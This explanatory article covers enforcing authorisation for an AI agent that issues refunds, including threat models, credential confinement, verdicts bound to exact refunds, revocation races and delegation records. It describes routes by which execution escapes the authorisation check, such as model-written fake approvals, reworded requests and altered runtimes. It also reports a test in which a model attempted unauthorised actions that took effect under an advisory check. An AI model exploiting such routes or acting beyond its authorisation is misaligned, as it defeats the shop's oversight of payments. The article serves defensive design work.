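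Both articles apply to two groups of systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the first group is the stand-alone systems covered by Annex III, in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The second is AI built into products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. An agent that screens job applicants would probably be high-risk, but one that issues refunds for coffee machines probably would not.

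The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems in Annex I products. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley notes. A grace period in Article 111(2) may exempt some systems already on the market by the new start dates, so their providers need to check it before relying on either date.

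## How execution can escape the authorisation node

An auditor can reconstruct a refund that went through the workflow, but a refund issued by another route may leave no record of a run, verdict or approval. Static analysis can find uncovered paths and repair loops in the graph, and replay tests can find ignored rejections and faults on resuming. A workflow can pass both kinds of test and still fail to control a payment, because both depend on assumptions about the workflow's environment.

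A threat model sets out such assumptions and what happens if they are false. Five matter most for the refund workflow:

| Assumption that can fail | Consequence for the refund | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Only the execute node can use the payment key | The shop pays a refund that authorise never checked | Credential confinement |
| Only trusted code writes the fields that routing reads | Text from a customer or the model ends up counting as an approval | Typed state with restricted writers |
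| The refund that goes out is the one authorise checked | The shop pays 510 euros on a verdict for 420 | A verdict tied to the exact arguments, with an expiry |
| A permission that held at the verdict still holds at the payment | The shop pays on the authority of a manager who has lost the right to approve | A fresh check at execution |
| The graph and saved state in use are the ones somebody checked | A waiting refund resumes on a path that skips authorise | Signed or immutable workflow definitions |

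### Keeping the payment key away from the agent

In the simplest version of the refund workflow, a single program runs the agent and the graph and holds the payment key. Any code in that program that can read the key can therefore pay a refund without going through a node.

Credential confinement moves the key into a separate payment service. The execute node sends the service a refund request and a reference to the approval. The service checks the authorisation and then makes the payment, so the key never leaves it. *Faramesh* suggests a looser version, similar to Auth0's, in which the system issues a credential only after a "permit" decision and limits it to the authorised action. Keeping the key in the service is stricter, because a tool that receives a credential could use it for something else until it expires.

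Moving the key helps only if no other working copies remain, and the nightly script may have one. If the shop replaces the key during the move, forgotten copies stop working, and any program that then breaks was using an unlisted route. Some staff can probably also issue refunds on the payment provider's website.

Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, describe what an organisation should state before it claims to control an agent's actions. The three work with a fourth author at a security company and are a different group from the *StateFlow* researchers. Applied to the shop, their list asks:

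- which effects need protection
- which components can produce those effects
- where the system checks authorisation
- which components and keys the shop has to trust
- which other routes to a payment it has closed
- which failures its claim does not cover

The drawback is that the shop has another service to secure and keep running. If it fails, the shop cannot pay any refunds, and staff will want an emergency route, which then belongs on the list too.

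### Testing "non-bypassable by construction"

*Faramesh*, which the company behind the product published in January 2026, calls its check the "action authorisation boundary". The boundary sits after the agent's last influence on a proposed action and before any outside effect. It follows one rule:

Exec(A) ⟺ B(A, P, S) = PERMIT.

Here A is the action in a standard form, P is the policy, S is the state of the system and B is the function that returns the decision. An action runs if and only if the decision is "permit". The paper describes this boundary as "non-bypassable by construction".

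The rule is a requirement that an installation may fail to meet. *Faramesh* classes any route around the boundary as "non-conformant", so a system with such a route falls outside the definition and doesn't refute the claim. The shop still has to find out whether its own system meets the requirement.

The paper assumes that tools obey the boundary's decisions and that developers have placed the boundary on every path to an effect. The check can run inside the agent's own program, as a separate process on the same machine, as a proxy in front of the tools, or as a hosted service. The first option is fast but assumes that nothing has compromised the machine, which is a weak assumption if the agent can run code there.

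The tests do not settle the matter either. A test tool rejected all 30,000 requests that lacked a valid signed permit for the action, and all 50,000 made under an outdated policy version, but the researcher had built it to reject such requests. The result shows that a tool that checks permits can refuse an action without one, but not what happens when a tool doesn't check them. *Faramesh* says elsewhere that checking permits at the tool is useful extra protection but not required for correctness, although these tests depend entirely on that check.

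The paper's coverage figure is also hard to reconcile with its other figures. The paper defines coverage as 1 minus the share of attempts that ran without a valid permit. It reports coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation, so by that definition about 7 in 10,000 attempts ran without one. It attributes the gap to deliberately injected faults and malformed requests. Either some actions did run without a permit, or the measure also counts requests that the tool rejected.

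Wu and colleagues make a narrower claim, which is more useful to a defender. They state that their design does not guarantee against bypass. Their main security result holds only if every route to the protected effect requires authorisation and the component that carries out the action does exactly what the system authorised. *Faramesh*'s claim is also reasonable under those conditions. Credential confinement meets the first condition, so the shop should work on that before adding another decision layer.

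Authorising each action adds little delay. *Faramesh* reports a median of 2.24 milliseconds per decision on one computer, with 95% of decisions taking under 10 milliseconds. Getting every tool to reject requests without a permit is likely to be much more work, especially for tools the shop does not own.

### State that the model can write

Any LangGraph node can write to any field of the state, so a false approval could get into the approval field, and authorise would accept it. The shop can reduce this risk by fixing the type of each field and limiting who may write to it:

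| Field | Permitted content | Only writer |
|---|---|---|
| Order and amount | An existing order number and a positive amount | Propose |
| Reason | Free text, which authorise does not read | Propose |
| Verdict | "Allow", "deny" or "ask a person", with a policy version | Authorise |
| Approval | Yes or no, with the reviewer, order, amount and time | The approval page, after a staff login |

The last column is only a convention unless something enforces it. For example, the shop could keep approvals in a separate database that only the approval page can write to, and have the authorise node read them from there.

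Tool results need similar treatment, because an email or a web page can contain text from anyone. Wu and colleagues describe ToolGate, a system that keeps a typed record of trusted facts. A tool's result can change that record only if it meets a condition the developer has set. For example, a lookup could update the order total, but free text in the same result could not update the approval.

*Faramesh* also removes free text before the decision. It converts requests to a standard form that keeps details such as the actor, operation, object and parameters, and discards the agent's explanation. In one example, a sentence and two differently structured requests to deploy a payments service all produce the same standard form. So if the conversion works correctly, the agent cannot get a different verdict by rewording a request.

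Values can pass these checks and still be false. For example, a refund of 420 euros can have the right type but be based on a false claim. *Faramesh* acknowledges that a check at this point cannot determine intent, because an honest request and a dishonest one can produce the same action.

Wu and colleagues get somewhat further by requiring evidence. A policy can specify which sources count and how recent the evidence must be. The system classifies each requirement as valid, unknown, missing, expired or in conflict, and only "valid" allows the action to proceed. For the shop, the policy could accept the order database as a source for the price but not the customer's message. But "valid" means only that the evidence satisfied the rule, and the database may still be wrong.

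Strict types need updating whenever the workflow changes, and a legitimate request may not fit them. If a customer wants a refund split between two cards and the state has no field for that, staff will have to handle it by hand.

### Tying a verdict to one refund

Sending edited refunds back through authorise fixes the repair loop in one graph. A stronger safeguard, similar to the identity condition in Guarded Commits, makes the payment service reject any refund that differs from the one authorise checked, whichever path it took. Wu and colleagues set out a way to do this in a profile called EBL-Core, published in September 2026. Applied to the shop, it works like this:

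1. The proposal must be complete. If a later step chooses the account that receives the money, that is a new action and needs a new decision.
2. The system puts the refund x, including the order, amount and recipient, into a standard form and computes its hash, id(x) = Commit(Canon(x)).
3. The system checks the refund against two policies. A root policy K sets firm limits, and an operational policy P can only make them stricter.
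4. The system records the decision in a "release contract", together with the hash, the policy versions, the evidence, the relevant circumstances and an expiry time.
5. If the decision is "allow", a separate component issues a grant, which permits one payment of exactly that refund.
6. The payment service checks the grant and the current conditions, marks the grant as used and pays.

The third step means that

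Allow(K, P) ⊆ Allow(K, ∅),

so every refund permitted under both policies would also be permitted under the root policy alone. The shop could put its 1,000-euro limit in the root policy and let a branch manager lower it to 800 during a sale, but not raise it.

The contract and the grant are separate, so an auditor can hold the contract and verify the decision without being able to pay anybody. The grant carries the authority to pay, so the shop has to protect it more carefully.

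Binding a verdict to a refund requires a careful definition of when two refunds are the same. *Faramesh* marks the hash of a single-use action as consumed after the action runs. If the shop owes a customer two separate refunds of 50 euros on the same order, both could have the same hash, and the system would treat the second as a duplicate. Adding the item number to the standard form would distinguish them. EBL-Core avoids this problem by tracking each grant separately, but the shop must then ensure that a duplicate request does not receive a second grant.

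The expiry period should start when the verdict is issued, since the refund may already have waited overnight for a reviewer. Ten minutes is enough for an ordinary payment. If the server crashes and doesn't recover until that afternoon, the refund needs a new verdict, but it doesn't need a new approval if the old approval still covers it. A very short expiry period would mean more refunds need new verdicts whenever the payment system is slow.

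### When authority ends before the payment

A verdict can become out of date before it expires, for example if a manager withdraws an approval or head office withdraws the manager's right to give one. In EBL-Core, a grant starts as "issued" and can then become "consumed", "expired" or "revoked", each of which is final.

At payment, the service checks that the grant is still "issued", that the refund has the same hash, and that both policies still permit the refund. If either policy's version has changed, the service rejects the grant and the workflow needs a new decision. Guarded Commits, by contrast, checks a waiting refund against the policy version fixed at the start.

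The check, the change to "consumed" and the payment must happen as a single step, for the same reason as the check for an earlier refund. Wu and colleagues tested this with a small program for financial transfers. In each of 100 trials, they sent 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, they ran a revocation and a payment at the same time, and the program never paid after a revocation. It also gave the expected result in 34 tests of individual decisions and 15 tests of changes to contracts and grants.

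These results show that the rules can work together in code. However, the simulated payment ran inside the same program, so one lock could cover everything. The shop cannot lock its bank's system, but it can mark the grant as consumed, send the payment immediately and use the payment key to look up the result if the reply gets lost. This prevents a second payment but leaves a short gap in which a revocation comes too late. It can also leave a grant consumed and the customer unpaid, which the scheduled search for approvals without a payment reference would find.

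*Faramesh* also concedes that entirely removing races between the check and the action would require locking the state of the whole system, which conflicts with its design. This qualifies its earlier claim that permits with an expiry and a revocation rule avoid ambiguity between the two steps. Workflow designs should therefore allow for some races even when they use such permits.

A fresh check adds a lookup to every payment and can reject payments that should go through. EBL-Core requires the recorded circumstances to be identical at the time of payment. In the paper's example, they include the account balance and a version number for the ledger, so any other payment from the account would probably invalidate the grant. The shop should therefore record only circumstances that affect the decision, such as whether the order already has a refund.

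### What a system has to remember about delegation

A fresh check also needs to know who granted each permission. Suppose head office lets a manager issue refunds, and the manager passes that right to the support agent. If the manager leaves and head office revokes the manager's right, the agent must stop issuing refunds, unless head office had also granted it the right directly. Before the manager left, a list of current permissions would have looked the same with or without the direct grant.

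In *ResidualAuth*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ask how much a system must remember to get such cases right. They represent people and agents as points in a graph, with an arrow for each grant. A person or agent has a right if a chain of arrows leads to them from the owner, which here is head office. Two histories count as equivalent only if every future sequence of grants, revocations and uses would be valid after both or after neither.

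They prove that, with N people and agents besides the owner, at least

2^(N(N−1)/2)

histories can agree completely on who can reach whom and still require different decisions later. To see why, imagine a chain from head office through all N of them. There are N(N−1)/2 possible shortcuts that skip at least one link, and adding any of them leaves everybody's current access unchanged. Each shortcut matters later, because it may keep somebody's access alive after other grants disappear.

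For ten people and agents, that is 45 separate yes-or-no facts. They take up almost no space, but a system that stores only current permissions has already lost them. Guessing does not make up for the loss. If a system keeps b bits about m such facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and someone then asks about one at random, the chance of a wrong answer is at least

h⁻¹(1 − b/m), for b ≤ m,

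where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) and the inverse gives a value between 0 and ½. A system that keeps half the information will be wrong at least 11% of the time on average.

The shop could reduce the records it has to keep by letting each agent receive a right from only one person. But the agent would then lose its access when that person leaves, because it cannot hold a second, independent grant. The shop also has to decide what happens if the manager returns. Choi and colleagues study one rule that reactivates the manager's old grants and another that deletes them at revocation. Deletion is safer for payments.

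The researchers then tested whether language models could handle such cases. They wrote pairs of histories with the same current permissions, later revocation and request, but opposite correct answers. A model scored on a pair only if it got both answers right, so always answering "deny" scored zero.

| Models | Information provided | Pairs answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Four open-weight models | An extract of up to 256 tokens | 0, 0, 0 and 2 of 16 |
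| The same four | The extract and a trusted decision on the request | 16, 16, 16 and 15 of 16 |
| GPT-5.6 | The extract | 0 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 | The full history | 30 of 32 |
| Qwen3.6 | Its own notes | 57 of 96 |
| Qwen3.6 | An exact record of grants | 94 of 96 |
| Gemma 4 | Its own notes | 61 of 96 |
| Gemma 4 | An exact record of grants | 88 of 96 |

The extracts were identical within each pair, so nobody could have answered both correctly, and GPT-5.6's score of zero is not evidence of poor reasoning. The open-weight models predictably did well once they received the answer. The tests with notes are more informative. Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 updated their notes, of up to 1,024 tokens, as events arrived, and an exact record would have fitted in that space. Gemma 4 sometimes kept a grant but lost the earlier grant it depended on. In other cases its notes were good enough, but it still answered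 wrongly.

The prompts may explain part of the gap, because they described the exact records as complete and the notes as possibly incomplete.

A final test ran Qwen 128 times with an advisory authorisation check and 128 times with an enforced one, in which a separate program checked a trusted record before each action. The model attempted eight unauthorised actions in each set. All eight took effect under the advisory check and none under the enforced one, but an exact check should block such actions by definition. Enforcement did not improve the model's judgement, since it answered no pair correctly in either set.

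The histories were artificial, and Choi and colleagues did not test a check whose record was out of date. Their results are still a good reason to keep the record of grants outside the model and have the payment service consult it directly. This requires somebody to enter every grant and departure promptly, including those that managers now arrange informally.

### Changes to the graph or saved state

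Static analysis and replay tests examine one version of a workflow, but a run may use another. A developer might change an edge after the checks, or somebody might edit the database that holds paused runs. The shop can guard against changed edges by signing each release. When a version passes its checks, the release system computes a hash of the nodes, edges and policy and signs it with a key that neither the agent nor an individual developer can use. Before starting or resuming a run, the runtime compares the signed hash with the hash of the version it is about to use, and stops if they differ.

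An altered runtime might skip that comparison, and the altered program could report the expected hash. The payment service should therefore also require proof of the release from a trusted component.

A simpler rule is to make definitions immutable, so that nobody can edit a published version. Any change becomes a new version with a new identifier. Wu and colleagues require this for policies, where each identifier must refer to one exact policy. If somebody could edit "policy 12" after the coffee-machine refund, the audit record would point to rules that did not exist when the shop paid. Graph definitions should be immutable for the same reason.

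Saved approvals need protection against forgery and reuse. If the approval page signs the reviewer's name, the order, the amount and the time, nobody can create a valid approval by editing the checkpoint database. But restoring an old backup could bring back an approval that the shop has already used, and its signature would still be valid. The payment service therefore also needs its own record of used approvals, stored outside that backup.

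In *Faramesh*, each entry in the decision log includes the hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. The paper describes this as evidence of tampering, not protection from it. Someone who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate the hashes that follow. Regularly copying the latest hash to a system under different control would expose the change.

Signing slows urgent fixes and does not correct a faulty graph. It also means the shop must decide what to do with refunds that are waiting when a new version comes out. The shop can let them finish on the old version, or restart them under the new one and ask reviewers to approve some again. If the change fixes a path that skips authorise, only a restart is safe.
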